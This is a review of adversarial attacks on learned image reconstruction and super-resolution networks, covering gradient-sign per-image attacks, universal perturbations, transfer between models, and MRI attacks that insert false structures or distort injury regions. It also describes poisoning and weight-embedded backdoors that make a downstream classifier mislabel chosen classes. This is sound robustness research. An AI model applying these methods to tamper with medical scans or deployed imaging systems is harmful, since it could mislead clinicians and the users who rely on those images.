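# Universal and per-image adversarial perturbations against learned image reconstruction and super-resolution

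## Learned reconstruction and the ways to attack it

Image reconstruction is the recovery of an image from indirect or incomplete data. For instance, a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner measures spatial frequencies, which software must turn into a picture. Super-resolution (SR), the production of a high-resolution image from a low-resolution one, is the same kind of problem, with the low-resolution image as the data. Over the past decade or so, trained neural networks have replaced hand-designed algorithms for much of this work because they usually produce better images in less time. However, an attacker can make such a network return a badly wrong image by adding a small, deliberately computed change that leaves the input looking normal. The attacker can compute a separate change for each image (a per-image perturbation) or a single change that works for every image (a universal perturbation).

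### One set of data, many images

Most work on these attacks starts from one equation:

y = Ax + e

Here x is the true image as a list of pixel values, A is a matrix that represents the measuring process, e is noise, and y is the measured data. A reconstruction model f takes y and returns an estimate f(y) of the image.

In super-resolution, A blurs the image and then discards pixels. In the Oak Ridge National Laboratory report *Deploying Adversarial Attacks in Super-Resolution Models*, Reid, Duba-Sullivan and colleagues (2025) applied a mild Gaussian blur and then kept every second pixel in each direction. This reduces a 256 × 256 image from 65,536 values per colour channel to 16,384.

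In MRI, A is a Fourier transform with gaps. The scanner records the image's spatial frequencies, which radiologists call k-space, but skips many of them to save time. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (Buğday, Saeys and Peck, 2026) says that a full scan would take several hours, while patients typically spend a few minutes in the machine. *Data augmentation for deep learning based accelerated MRI reconstruction with limited data* (2021) writes the skipping as a binary mask that sets every unsampled frequency to zero. If a scanner has several receiver coils, each coil records its own version of the image, weighted towards the region it covers, and the mask applies to all of them. *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction* (Antun, Renna and colleagues, 2019) tested four MRI networks, which worked from between 15% and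 60% of the frequencies.

Either way, there are fewer measurements than unknowns, so the data do not determine a unique image. If a pattern v satisfies Av = 0, adding any multiple of v to an image x leaves the data unchanged. These patterns make up the null space (or kernel) of A, which has at least 49,152 dimensions per colour channel in the Oak Ridge example. In single-coil MRI, it contains every pattern composed only of skipped frequencies. Noise allows still more candidate images, because their measurements then only need to be close to y.

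Most of the images that could have produced y look like static, and one can rule them out. In *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) call the remaining, realistic images the feasible set. If two images in this set differ by a lesion, no method can tell from y alone whether the lesion is there. They prove that a model that returns only realistic images consistent with the data cannot insert a false detail above a certain size. One can estimate that size from the measuring process and the set of realistic images. They also prove that a model that is very stable, or that returns a narrow range of answers consistent with the data, will insert small false details for some inputs, even without an attack.

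A reconstruction method therefore needs a rule, beyond fitting the data, for choosing among the candidates. Classical methods use an explicit rule. Total-variation minimisation, for example, takes the image with the least overall change between neighbouring pixels among those that fit the data. A network learns its rule from many pairs of data y and true image x. Training adjusts the network's weights until f(y) is close to x, usually in squared distance. *The troublesome kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2020) describes this as learning the structure of typical images implicitly. The texture in an enlarged photograph comes partly from the small image and partly from the training set, and the output doesn't show which part is which.

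Suppose two images x and x′ differ visibly but have nearly the same measurements, and the network reconstructs both with an error of at most η. Then changing the measurements by the tiny amount A(x′ − x) changes the output by at least ‖x′ − x‖ − 2η. The network must therefore be highly sensitive at that point, which an attacker can exploit. Gottschling and colleagues call this a lack of kernel awareness. They argue that typical training produces it by rewarding the recovery of fine differences without accounting for how little those differences change the measurements.

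Researchers dispute whether trained networks are this steep. A reconstruction model's output doesn't have to jump, as a classifier's must when the label changes, and accurate and stable methods already exist for many of these problems. Antun and colleagues nevertheless found all six networks they tested unstable to tiny perturbations, to small structural changes in the image, or to both. Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, trained more than 25 networks and found, in every scenario, some that withstood worst-case noise at least as well as total-variation minimisation. They suspect that training on noiseless data causes some of the instability. The two results are compatible. The equation makes steep networks possible and even attractive, but the steepness of a particular network has to be measured.

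### The perturbation and its budget

An adversarial perturbation is a small change δ to a model's input, chosen to degrade the output as much as possible. In super-resolution, the attacker adds it to the low-resolution image. In MRI, the attacker can add it to the measurements, as Genzel and colleagues did, or to the image before measurement. The choice often makes little difference, because in many measurement processes any change to the measurements can result from some change to the image.

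A perturbation δ counts as "small" if its norm is at most a chosen number ε, the perturbation budget. The maximum norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the largest change to any single value, so a budget of 8 lets the attacker change every pixel by up to 8 of 255 grey levels. The Euclidean norm, ‖δ‖₂, is the square root of the sum of all squared changes, so a budget in this norm limits the total and lets the attacker concentrate most of the change in one part of the image.

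*Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) introduced universal perturbations for image classifiers. It limited them to 10 in the maximum norm or 2,000 in the Euclidean norm, each about 4% of the norm of an average image. Spread evenly over a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a Euclidean norm of 2,000 changes each value by about 5 grey levels. *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues, 2017) used the same two limits. The Euclidean limit produced a pattern with a bird-like figure in one corner, while the maximum-norm limit produced a pattern that filled the frame.

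Perturbation budgets for MRI do not translate into grey levels, so the 0.000001 that Buğday and colleagues allowed, in the units of the raw frequency data, cannot be compared with 8 out of 255. Within one experiment, though, a larger budget makes the attack stronger. *RefSR-Adv* (2026), an attack on super-resolution models that use a second image as a reference, did more damage with every increase in the budget.

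To say how far apart two images are, the field mostly uses the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

PSNR = 20 · log₁₀(255 / RMSE)

For 8-bit images, PSNR is 20 log10(255/RMSE), where RMSE is the root mean squared difference between the pixels of the two images, so a higher PSNR means closer images. If every pixel changes by 8 grey levels, the RMSE is 8 and the PSNR is about 30.1 dB. A perturbation with a maximum norm of at most 8 therefore cannot lower the input's PSNR below this value.

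Choi, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Robustness of Deep Image Super-Resolution Against Adversarial Attacks*, treat two images as visually identical if the PSNR between them is above 30 dB. This is a rule of thumb, since PSNR ignores the location and shape of a change, but their attacked inputs were usually well above the threshold. For EDSR, a widely used super-resolution network, an attack with a budget of 8 on a small standard test set gave a PSNR of 41.37 dB between the attacked and clean inputs, but only 17.05 dB between the corresponding outputs. These values correspond to a typical change of roughly 2 grey levels in the input and roughly 36 in the output.

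An attacker normally finds an effective perturbation δ by following the gradient, which measures how the output responds to a small change in each input value. This requires white-box access, which is knowledge of the model's structure and weights. An attacker with black-box access sees only inputs and outputs, but can compute δ on another model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also affects the target model.

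### One maximisation per image, or one for all

With these pieces in place the two kinds of attack are two versions of one problem. Choi and colleagues state both for super-resolution. For a per-image perturbation, the attacker solves this for each input y:

maximise ‖f(y + δ) − f(y)‖₂ over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

For a universal perturbation, the attacker collects K sample inputs y₁, …, y_K and solves once:

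maximise (1/K) · Σₖ ‖f(yₖ + δ) − f(yₖ)‖₂ over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

A universal attack uses one perturbation, which the attacker computes in advance and then adds to images that played no part in the computation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues stress that attacking a new image this way takes only an addition, whereas a per-image attack needs a new optimisation with full knowledge of the model each time. The addition requires images of a fixed size, so Choi and colleagues had to crop theirs to a common format.

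Averaged over the K sample images, the shared perturbation δ can do at most as much damage as the strongest per-image perturbations, because δ cannot damage any image more than that image's own strongest perturbation does. The inequality does not show how large the gap is. Both searches are non-convex problems, so an attacker can find a strong perturbation but cannot prove that it is the strongest. Genzel and colleagues ran their search from several random starting points and kept the most damaging result.

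Definitions vary slightly between papers, which affects what a reported number means. The original universal perturbation for classifiers had to change the label of at least a stated share of images. A reconstruction has no label, so an average distance is used instead, and that average can be high because a few images are badly degraded while the rest change little. Genzel and colleagues measure the distance from the true image rather than from the clean output f(y), so their measure includes the errors that the model makes without any attack.

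### Spoiling the image, or only its label

Both formulas above aim to spoil the reconstruction, but an attack need not spoil all of it. Buğday and colleagues computed perturbations that add a chosen false detail, a short white line, to the centre of a scan. Inside a small region, their objective pushes the output to match a target image with the line drawn in, and elsewhere to match the clean reconstruction. A radiologist would get a believable picture showing a feature that is not in the patient's body.

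The other aim is to cause errors in a later model while leaving the image visibly unchanged, or nearly so. Many systems pass the reconstructed image to a downstream classifier, a second network that labels it, and the attacker wants an output that looks good to a person but gets the wrong label. *The Double-Edged Sword of Data-Driven Super-Resolution* (Duba-Sullivan, Young and Reid, 2026) defines this aim precisely. The attacker picks a source class to be mislabeled (war planes, in the experiments) and a target class to supply the wrong label (tractor trailers), and wants images from every other class to keep their correct labels.

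A manipulated model can cause misclassification without lowering measured image quality. A classifier with only five classes labeled 80% of the war planes in a small test set as tractor trailers after one of their manipulated models had processed the images. That model's average PSNR against the true images was 27.59 dB, slightly better than the clean model's 27.34 dB, so a check on image quality would have passed it.

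Universal and per-image perturbations can each serve either aim. For classifiers, Poursaeed and colleagues built both kinds with and without a chosen target label, and succeeded with all four combinations.

### Input, training data, weights

An attacker can interfere at three points, and each calls for different access.

The most obvious point of attack is the input when the model is in use. The attacker must get altered data into the running system and, for the strongest attacks, needs white-box access to the model. Reid and colleagues think this is plausible where people download images from public collections or where an automated pipeline fetches them from outside. They also note that small differences in software, even in rounding rules, can make such an attack much less effective. A per-image attacker must also see each image before it reaches the model, while a universal attacker only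 needs a way to add the same pattern every time.

An attacker can also intervene earlier, by placing altered examples in a dataset that somebody will use to train a model. This requires no control over the finished system. The usual result is a backdoor, where the model works normally until a particular trigger appears in the input, and then returns what the attacker chose. Someone must still deliver the trigger when the model is used. Poisoning can also work without a trigger. The attacker perturbs the high-resolution images that the model learns to imitate, hoping that it will learn to add the perturbation too. The attacker needs the downstream classifier to compute these perturbations.

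The last type, the weight-embedded attack, targets the model's weights. The attacker trains or fine-tunes the reconstruction model with a harmful goal added to the ordinary one, then publishes it or replaces a genuine copy with it. The attacker needs training images, computing time and a classifier to train against, but has nothing left to do once the model is in use. The user feeds in clean images, and the model adds the harmful change. Duba-Sullivan and colleagues consider this arguably the more realistic threat, since practitioners routinely download pretrained models or pay others to fine-tune them. That seems right for openly shared super-resolution networks, but less obviously right for a scanner whose manufacturer trains its own model. They tested the attack only on the classifier it was trained against, so their results don't show whether a user with a different classifier would be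 safe.

Wherever an attack enters the system, it is of little use once people notice it. Reid and colleagues observe that a user who notices the failures may stop using the model. Visibility is whether a person notices the change in a single image. Behavioural detectability is whether the system's errors are frequent enough, or affect enough kinds of image, to make people suspicious. Statistical detectability is whether a test on one or many images can distinguish attacked images from clean ones. *Detection of Adversarial Attacks on Super-Resolvers Using Spectral Features* (Reid, Duba-Sullivan and Allen, 2026) presents a test that often can, using only the frequency content of the output.

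## Perturbations computed for each image

An attacker usually computes a per-image perturbation by searching in small steps. In 2019, Choi and colleagues set out the standard search for super-resolution by adapting the iterative fast gradient sign method, an attack on image classifiers. Later attacks on super-resolution and MRI models mostly repeat the same steps but change the quantity they maximise or where they add the perturbation.

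### The gradient-sign attack

The attacker passes the clean low-resolution image y through the model and keeps the output f(y). The search then repeats three operations T times, starting from a perturbation δ at or near zero:

1. Pass y + δ through the model and compute the loss L(δ) = ‖f(y + δ) − f(y)‖₂, the distance between the attacked and the clean output.
2. Compute the gradient of L and keep only its signs, which show whether raising each input value would increase or reduce the loss.
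3. Raise or lower every input value by ε/T according to its sign, and clip the result.

In one line:

δ ← clip(δ + (ε/T) · sign ∇L(δ))

Clipping replaces a number outside an allowed range with the nearest number in that range. Here it keeps the values of y + δ between black and white, and each entry of δ between −ε and ε, where ε is the budget.

Keeping only the gradient's signs suits the maximum norm because, to first order, the most damaging small step changes every value by the full amount allowed, in whichever direction raises the loss. The steps have to be small because the gradient approximates the loss only near the current image and changes as δ grows.

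The loss uses the model's own clean output in place of the true high-resolution image, which an attacker does not have. As a result, the loss and its gradient are both zero at δ = 0, so gradient-based optimization cannot start there. A random starting perturbation, which both *RefSR-Adv* and Buğday and colleagues use, avoids this problem.

Choi and colleagues took 50 steps. With a budget of 8, each step moves a pixel by 0.16 grey levels, so a pixel reaches the limit only if all 50 steps move it in the same direction. This helps explain why their attacked images differed from the originals by much less than the budget allowed.

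They attacked eight networks that enlarge an image four times in each direction, using the developers' published weights. The smallest, CARN-M, has 0.3 million parameters and the largest, EDSR, has 43.1 million. For comparison, they also attacked bicubic interpolation, a fixed formula that fits smooth curves through neighbouring pixels. The images came from three standard test sets, Set5, Set14 and BSD100, which contain 5, 14 and 100 images. The budgets were 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 grey levels.

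For EDSR on Set5 with a budget of 8, PSNR fell by 24.32 dB, from 41.37 dB at the input to 17.05 dB at the output. Each 20 dB drop means ten times the error per pixel, so that error grew by a factor of 10^(24.32/20), or about 16. The output also has 16 times as many pixels as the input, so the Euclidean norm of the error grew by a factor of about 66. Both PSNR values are averages over five images, so the factor describes a typical image, not a particular one.

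Bicubic interpolation was the only method whose output did not deteriorate much more than its input. It produces blurrier enlargements of clean images than the networks do, but it has no learned textures for a perturbation to trigger. The networks' outputs mostly showed fingerprint-like patterns, and ESRGAN's were degraded all over.

### Which networks amplify most

ESRGAN has the same structure as RRDB, another of the eight networks, and differs only in training. It is trained as part of a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a second network learns to distinguish ESRGAN's outputs from real photographs, and ESRGAN is penalised when the two are easy to tell apart. On BSD100 with a budget of 8, the attack left RRDB's outputs at 14.59 dB and ESRGAN's at 9.57 dB, which correspond to typical errors of about 48 and 85 grey levels.

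Since the structure is the same, the difference must come from the training. Choi and colleagues attribute it to the sharp textures that GAN training encourages. A model that turns faint patterns in a small image into sharp detail does the same with a faint perturbation. The other GAN-trained network in the test, 4PP-EUSR, also did badly.

*Deep Image Destruction* (Choi, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) found further support in a broader comparison of 16 models for five tasks. SRGAN and SRResNet are another pair of models with the same structure but different training, and the GAN-trained model again produced the more damaged images. Denoising models mostly resisted the attack because they had learned to remove faint, irrelevant patterns like the perturbations. Super-resolution models were most vulnerable to perturbations at high spatial frequencies, from which they infer hidden texture, while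 deblurring models were more vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations.

That comparison ranks models by input PSNR divided by output PSNR. For the EDSR case above, the ratio would be about 2.4. The ratio is useful for ordering models, but it is not an amplification factor because PSNR is logarithmic.

Across the eight networks, more parameters or more layers also tended to go with more damage. Eight networks are too few to separate size from their other differences, so the comparison between EDSR and EDSR-baseline is clearer evidence. EDSR-baseline is a version of EDSR with 1.5 million parameters instead of 43.1 million. On BSD100, EDSR's outputs fell to 16.14 dB, while EDSR-baseline's fell only to 19.19 dB and those of the tiny CARN-M only to 26.66 dB.

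In the 2019 experiments, Choi and colleagues also tested whether vulnerability can be predicted without running an attack. For each image, they drew 1,024 random perturbations of at most one grey level, measured how steeply the loss rose at each, and used the largest value as an index of vulnerability. This index correlated strongly with the damage the actual attack caused. ESRGAN had the highest values, and within each network the index also identified the images that the attack damaged most. Vulnerability therefore depends partly on the image, and an attack computed separately for each image can exploit this.

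A perturbation can also damage parts of the image that the attacker didn't change. In Choi and colleagues' partial attack, the perturbation covers only the middle half of the image's width and height, and the loss counts only the error outside that region. The error spreads outwards because convolutional networks compute each pixel from a neighbourhood of other pixels that widens with each layer. The damage was much smaller than under the full attack, but ESRGAN's unperturbed border still fell below 30 dB in every test except the one with the smallest budget on Set5.

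The networks ranked in the same order as under the full attack, and Choi and colleagues conclude that this spreading accounts for the differences in vulnerability. The matching order fits that explanation but does not establish it, because a network that amplifies everything strongly would do badly in both tests anyway.

### From one network to another

To measure transfer, Choi and colleagues tried every pairing of their eight networks on BSD100 with a budget of 8. Some of the output PSNRs, in decibels, are below. Lower values mean more damage.

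| Perturbation computed on | Effect on EDSR | Effect on RCAN | Effect on ESRGAN | Effect on CARN-M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDSR | 16.14 | 25.82 | 16.26 | 37.74 |
| EDSR-baseline | 24.44 | 23.65 | 15.15 | 33.62 |
| RCAN | 30.57 | 15.89 | 18.94 | 40.46 |
| ESRGAN | 28.64 | 28.59 | 9.57 | 36.56 |
| CARN-M | 27.34 | 27.20 | 16.27 | 26.66 |

Perturbations computed on a network always damaged it more than those computed on other networks, usually by a wide margin. When a perturbation was transferred, the damage depended at least as much on the network attacked as on the network used to compute it. Perturbations from any of the other seven networks pushed ESRGAN below 19 dB, about as low as EDSR fell under an attack computed on EDSR itself. No transferred perturbation brought CARN-M below 33 dB, which is above the 30 dB threshold for visual identity.

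Transfer was also asymmetric. A perturbation computed on EDSR-baseline lowered EDSR to 24.44 dB, while one computed on EDSR left EDSR-baseline at 32.88 dB. Perturbations computed on RCAN, a network of 815 convolutional layers, transferred worst. Choi and colleagues suggest that RCAN recovers texture differently from the other networks, so a perturbation tuned to it has little effect on them.

The same search can steer the output towards a chosen picture. The attacker replaces the clean output in the loss with a target image and takes steps that reduce the distance between the output and the target. Choi and colleagues took two neighbouring frames of a video, one with the subject's eyes open and one with them half closed, and attacked the first with the second as the target, using a budget of 16. Ten of 20 observers saw closed eyes in the result. In another test, an attack on ESRGAN changed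 the number 87 on a score card to 89, and all 20 observers read 89. In both tests the target differed from the original only in a small area, so they show only that an attacker can edit a detail, not replace a whole picture.

### Newer super-resolution models

The 2019 attack requires the complete output image at every step. This takes a lot of computation for arbitrary-scale models, each of which can enlarge an image by any factor. Such a model turns the input image into a grid of features, then uses a small network to compute the colour at any requested coordinate. The small network runs once for each output pixel, and at scale 30 the output has 900 times as many pixels as the input.

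In *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack against Arbitrary-scale Super-resolution*, Huang, Luo and colleagues (2025) divided the image into as many blocks as the input has pixels, drew four random coordinates in each block, and compared the attacked and clean colours only at those points. The amount of computation then no longer depends on the scale, and one perturbation damages the image at every scale.

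LIIF, the original model of this type, was tested on 100 images with a budget of 8. The perturbed inputs measured 38.36 dB, while the outputs fell to 17.85 dB at scale 2, 16.62 dB at scale 4 and 17.75 dB at scale 30. Sampling weakened the attack very little, since the older method, which computes its loss on the whole output, reached 16.37 dB at scale 4. The outputs fell to 27.10 dB even at scale 1.01, which adds only a few pixels, so the network's processing itself amplifies the perturbation.

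The outputs of another model, CiaoSR, fell further, to between 12 and 13.2 dB on the same images. However, its perturbed inputs were at only 32.80 dB, because the search used more of the same perturbation budget. The output figures alone therefore overstate how much more vulnerable CiaoSR is.

Huang and colleagues also replaced the equal steps of the 2019 search with steps that start large and shrink. On LIIF at scale 8, this lowered the output's PSNR from 22.87 to 17.07 dB with the same model and perturbation budget. Because a better search can find a lower PSNR, the PSNR measured under an attack is only an upper limit on the model's worst-case PSNR, and some of the older figures may overstate the models' robustness.

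A second loss term, added to improve transfer, increases colour differences between neighbouring points, on the reasoning that all super-resolution models struggle with fine detail. The gain was small. At scale 4, a perturbation computed on LIIF lowered a related model, LTE, to 24.88 dB instead of 25.42 dB, whereas LTE's own perturbation lowered it to 17.14 dB.

Sixty people compared images in pairs. They were undecided between clean and attacked inputs in 44% of cases and otherwise split almost evenly. When they compared the enlarged versions, they preferred the clean one in 84% of cases. A face detector's accuracy fell from 77% on clean enlargements to 20% on attacked ones. The attack works only on models that accept coordinates, so it cannot replace the 2019 method for models with a fixed scale.

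Reference-based models copy texture from a high-resolution reference picture of similar content, which an attacker can also perturb. *RefSR-Adv*, from January 2026, perturbs only this reference and leaves the low-resolution image unchanged, so a checksum or digital signature on the low-resolution image would still match. It uses the usual search, with 50 steps and a budget of 8.

The experiments covered four models on three datasets, with two differently trained versions of each model. PSNR against the true image fell by 2.04 to 12.01 dB. On one dataset, DATSR dropped from 27.76 to 17.12 dB, while random noise with the same budget lowered its PSNR by only 0.14 dB. DATSR and SSMTF, which match textures at the reference image's full resolution, lost at least 7.7 dB in every test. TTSR and MASA-SR first shrink the reference image, which smooths away part of the perturbation, and they lost at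 most 6.2 dB. Training for realistic texture increased the damage for every model except SSMTF, as it had for ESRGAN.

*RefSR-Adv* also reports more damage when the reference is more similar to the low-resolution image. DATSR lost 10.64 dB with the most similar references and 8.63 dB with the least similar, but its attacked outputs were almost equally bad, at 17.12 and 17.56 dB. Most of the gap comes from the clean outputs, which were better with the more similar references. For SSMTF, the attacked outputs differed by 1.22 dB, which supports the claim better.

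All these results assume white-box access. The four models match and merge textures in different ways, and *RefSR-Adv* describes transferring perturbations between them as an unsolved problem.

### Perturbing the frequency data of a scan

An attack on the frequency data (k-space) of an MRI scan needs a different kind of limit on the perturbation's size. *On Instabilities of Conventional Multi-Coil MRI Reconstruction to Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2021) points out that signals are far stronger at the centre of k-space than at its edges, so no single per-value limit suits both. A common solution is to limit the perturbation's Euclidean norm to a small percentage of the norm of the data. After each step, the search scales the whole perturbation down to fit this limit instead of clipping each value. Each frequency is a wave across the entire image, so changing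 one alters every pixel a little.

Antun and colleagues found trained networks unstable, while Genzel and colleagues found some at least as robust as total-variation minimisation. Part of this disagreement comes from their experimental setups. Antun and colleagues perturbed the complete image before the simulated scan. Zhang and colleagues object that a real attacker wouldn't have the complete image, because an accelerated scan never records one. Genzel and colleagues perturbed the measurements directly, and their results varied with the pattern of skipped frequencies.

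A fair comparison must also attack each method with perturbations computed for that method, since a perturbation tuned to a network may well not affect a classical algorithm. Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel made this comparison in 2021 and, according to Buğday and colleagues, found both the networks and the classical algorithms vulnerable. Buğday and colleagues think the literature as a whole favours the view that classical methods are stable and networks are not, but they see no consensus.

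Zhang and colleagues tested conventional methods on knee scans from 15 receiver coils, using about a quarter of the frequencies. CG-SENSE computes the image whose simulated coil signals best match the recorded ones, and GRAPPA fills in skipped frequencies from recorded neighbours. Neither uses a network trained on other patients' scans. Perturbations were limited to 1/255 of the brightest value in the zero-filled image, which is made by setting every skipped frequency to zero. A single gradient-sign step on CG-SENSE produced a perturbation that made both methods fail visibly. Compressed sensing, which adds a rule favouring simple images, also failed under a perturbation computed on CG-SENSE.

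They then attacked a trained network that alternates between a learned clean-up of the image and a linear correction that brings the image closer to the measured data. Passing the attacked input once through the clean-up changed it little, but passing it once through the correction visibly degraded it. Much of the instability in networks of this design therefore seems to come from the linear correction, which conventional methods also use.

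This evidence is limited because Zhang and colleagues show example images but give no error values. Another weakness is that they limit the perturbation's size in the zero-filled image. If the coils barely detect some pattern, a tiny change to that pattern in the image can require a much larger change in the frequency data. Their test is therefore harsher than adding equally tiny noise to the measurements. It still shows that conventional methods can be unstable, but it does not refute Genzel and colleagues' findings on total variation.

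Antun and colleagues tested whether small changes can make networks fail badly, while Genzel and colleagues tested whether networks do worse than a good classical method at the same noise level. Theory suggests that the noise level also matters. *Deep neural networks can stably solve high-dimensional, noisy, non-linear inverse problems* (2022) describes evidence that networks cannot stably reach very high accuracy when noise is tiny, and argues that when noise is high, their errors can stay modest relative to the noise. Networks can therefore look more fragile in an experiment with nearly clean data than in one with noisier data.

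### Attacks on the diagnosis

Averaging error over a whole scan can hide errors in the few pixels that a radiologist needs. Genzel and colleagues had noted that diagnostically relevant regions remained largely unaffected. Morshuis, Gatidis and colleagues (2022) targeted those regions in *Adversarial Robustness of MR Image Reconstruction under Realistic Perturbations*. They used knee scans from fastMRI, a public collection, with boxes marking injuries and other abnormalities, and their loss included only the error inside the boxes.

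The perturbations targeted two networks used in much of this research. The U-Net cleans up the flawed zero-filled image. The end-to-end variational network (E2E-VarNet) alternates between learned clean-up and correction towards the measured data. The perturbation could reach 2.5% of the norm of each coil's data, similar in scale to the thermal noise every scanner produces.

Both networks lost quality at about the same rate, although the E2E-VarNet's images were better to begin with. In one case, at eightfold acceleration and 2% noise, the complete scan showed a mild sprain of a knee ligament. A senior radiologist who worked on the analysis judged that the attacked U-Net image could pass for an acute injury, and the attacked E2E-VarNet image for an old tear. When the attack targeted the whole image, it changed the marked region much less. This partly reconciles the result with that of Genzel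 and colleagues, because an attack on the whole image uses most of its budget to change other parts of the image.

A perturbation of this size would not stand out from thermal noise. Thermal noise itself is unlikely to have the same effect, because random noise almost never points in the worst of so many possible directions.

In their second attack, Morshuis and colleagues rotated the patient's image by up to 5° before the simulated scan, trying every angle in steps of 0.1°, and rotated the result back. This did less damage than noise, but it is more worrying because a sizeable range of angles caused damage and a patient could easily lie at one of them. In one example, a rotation of 4.9° blurred a ligament enough to suggest a tear. Limited computing power forced the team to use reduced versions of both networks. They expect the full versions to behave similarly but have not shown this.

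Buğday and colleagues went from damaging a region to choosing what appears in it, with an attack in February 2026 that inserts a short white line into the reconstruction. They tested it on fastMRI knee and brain scans, using published U-Net and E2E-VarNet weights and 150 steps per scan. The target is the model's own clean output with the line drawn in, so unlike Morshuis and colleagues, they didn't need a fully sampled image.

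On multi-coil brain scans, the PSNR between the clean and attacked zero-filled images averaged 61.72 dB for the U-Net and 60.10 dB for the E2E-VarNet. Between the reconstructions, it was 26.00 dB for the U-Net and 41.72 dB for the E2E-VarNet. Relative to image brightness, the error grew about 61 times in the U-Net and 8 times in the E2E-VarNet. In the other three combinations of model and data, it grew 9 to 12 times. Results varied widely from scan to scan, with a standard deviation of 11 dB for the U-Net on brain images.

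The attack was less precise than its design suggests, since the distortions often reached far beyond the small target region. In knee scans the shape of the joint changed, and in brain scans folds appeared that the patient did not have. Such errors may be more dangerous than the line because they look like anatomy, although the attacker did not choose them.

Buğday and colleagues take final loss values of around 10⁻⁸ or less as a sign of success. Those values are hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the images, because the whole perturbation budget was only 10⁻⁶. The attack has so far inserted only lines. They propose copying real abnormalities from other scans, which would be a far more serious test. They judged the false structures themselves, without a radiologist's reading.

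Diffusion models reconstruct a scan by starting from random noise and removing it over many steps, while pulling the emerging image towards the measured frequencies. They learn what scans look like without training on pairs of incomplete data and finished images, which might seem to make them harder to attack. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *On Instabilities of Unsupervised Denoising Diffusion Models in Magnetic Resonance Imaging Reconstruction*, used 108 brain scans to compute perturbations on two supervised networks, then fed the perturbed data to a diffusion model.

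The perturbations transferred to the diffusion model. At 1% of the norm of the data, one of them distorted the grey matter in the reconstruction. Larger ones produced a grain like random noise, which Han and colleagues think a clinician would find harder to recognise as an error than the artefacts of the supervised networks. The similarity curves and a few annotated images show that such failures occur, but do not measure how often they would mislead anyone. Transfer also saves an attacker work, because a direct attack would have to follow the gradient through all 2,000 network evaluations the diffusion model needed per image, or find a shortcut.

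### What each attack costs

Every step of a per-image search runs the model forwards and backwards. Huang and colleagues needed between 3.64 and 27.56 seconds per image on a professional graphics card, depending on the model and the test set, for inputs of roughly 100 pixels a side. Their average for CiaoSR on photographs of buildings was 20.80 seconds, at which rate a thousand images would take almost six hours. That is acceptable for an archive but far too slow for live video. The universal attack of Choi and colleagues needs only one search for all images, but it does slightly less damage.

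Computing time is probably a smaller obstacle than getting access to each input before the model processes it. For a scan, the attacker must intercept the raw data between the receiver coils and the reconstruction software. The reference-based attack requires both images, because the search depends on how the model matches one to the other. An attacker who can intercept a scan's raw data could often alter the finished picture too, which would be simpler. The per-image attack is the better choice only if someone checks the output against the data, or if the attacker can reach the input but no later stage.

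Someone who controls a model's training can compute the perturbations in advance. Researchers have used the Carlini-Wagner attack, another per-image method, to make training data for models that add the perturbation themselves.

Image owners already have access to the images they would perturb. Huang and colleagues suggest that picture agencies and streaming services could perturb their low-resolution previews before publishing them, so that anyone who enlarges a preview with a super-resolution model gets a spoiled picture. The owner would have enough time to compute a perturbation for each image but would not know which model a copier will use, so the protection would depend on how well the perturbation transfers to that model.

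## One perturbation for all images

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the first universal perturbations for image classifiers, and Choi and colleagues adapted the idea to super-resolution three years later.

### The original attack on classifiers

Let k(x) be the label that a classifier gives to an image x. A universal perturbation δ has to meet two conditions:

‖δ‖ ≤ ε

P[k(x + δ) ≠ k(x)] ≥ r

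The first condition keeps the pattern within the budget ε. The second requires the classifier's label for a randomly chosen natural image to change with probability at least r, which the attacker picks in advance. The fooling rate is the share of images whose label changes. It includes images that the classifier had already mislabeled, so it isn't quite the same as the drop in accuracy.

The attacker builds the pattern by going through the sample images one at a time, skipping any whose label the current pattern already changes. For each remaining image, the attacker computes the smallest additional change that would change its label and adds it to the pattern. If the pattern then exceeds the budget, the attacker replaces it with the nearest pattern that fits. One correction can undo another, so this usually takes several passes through the set. The attacker stops once the fooling rate on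 the sample images reaches r.

This procedure finds a pattern that works, but it need not be the smallest or strongest. Going through the images in a different order gives a different pattern. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues made five patterns this way for the network GoogLeNet, and the normalised inner product of any two was at most 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

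"Universal adversarial perturbations" reports patterns fitted to 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, and tested on 50,000 others. When each pixel value could change by at most 10 grey levels, the fooling rate (the share of photographs whose predicted label changed) on the unseen photographs ranged from 77.8% for VGG-19 to 93.7% for VGG-F. Across six networks, and whether the limit was on each pixel value or on the pattern's Euclidean norm, this rate was never more than 2.4 percentage points below the rate on the fitted photographs. On CaffeNet, a universal pattern with a Euclidean norm of 2,000 changed about 85% of the labels, while random noise of the same norm changed 10%. This difference suggests that different images are vulnerable in overlapping directions.

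The patterns also transferred between networks. The one computed on VGG-19 fooled each of the five other networks on more than 53% of images, and the lowest rate for any pair of networks was 39%.

### One pattern for super-resolution

Without labels, there is no boundary to push an image across, so Choi and colleagues let all K sample images shape the pattern at once. If F(δ) is the average distance between attacked and clean outputs over the sample, each of the T steps is:

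δ ← clip(δ + (ε/T) · sign ∇F(δ))

The attacker adds the current pattern to every sample image, runs the images through the network and averages the gradients. Every value in the pattern then moves by ε/T in the direction that raises the average damage. If the gradients from two images have opposite signs at a pixel, the larger one determines the direction, so images that are easy to damage have more influence on the result.

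As in the per-image search, a second clip keeps each perturbed image between black and white, but here its effect varies from image to image. For example, the clip removes any brightening by the pattern where a photograph is already pure white.

Optimizing a universal perturbation for fifty steps on 100 images takes 5,000 gradient computations, as many as a separate fifty-step attack on each image. The universal perturbation saves computation only when it is applied to additional images, because they require no new gradients.

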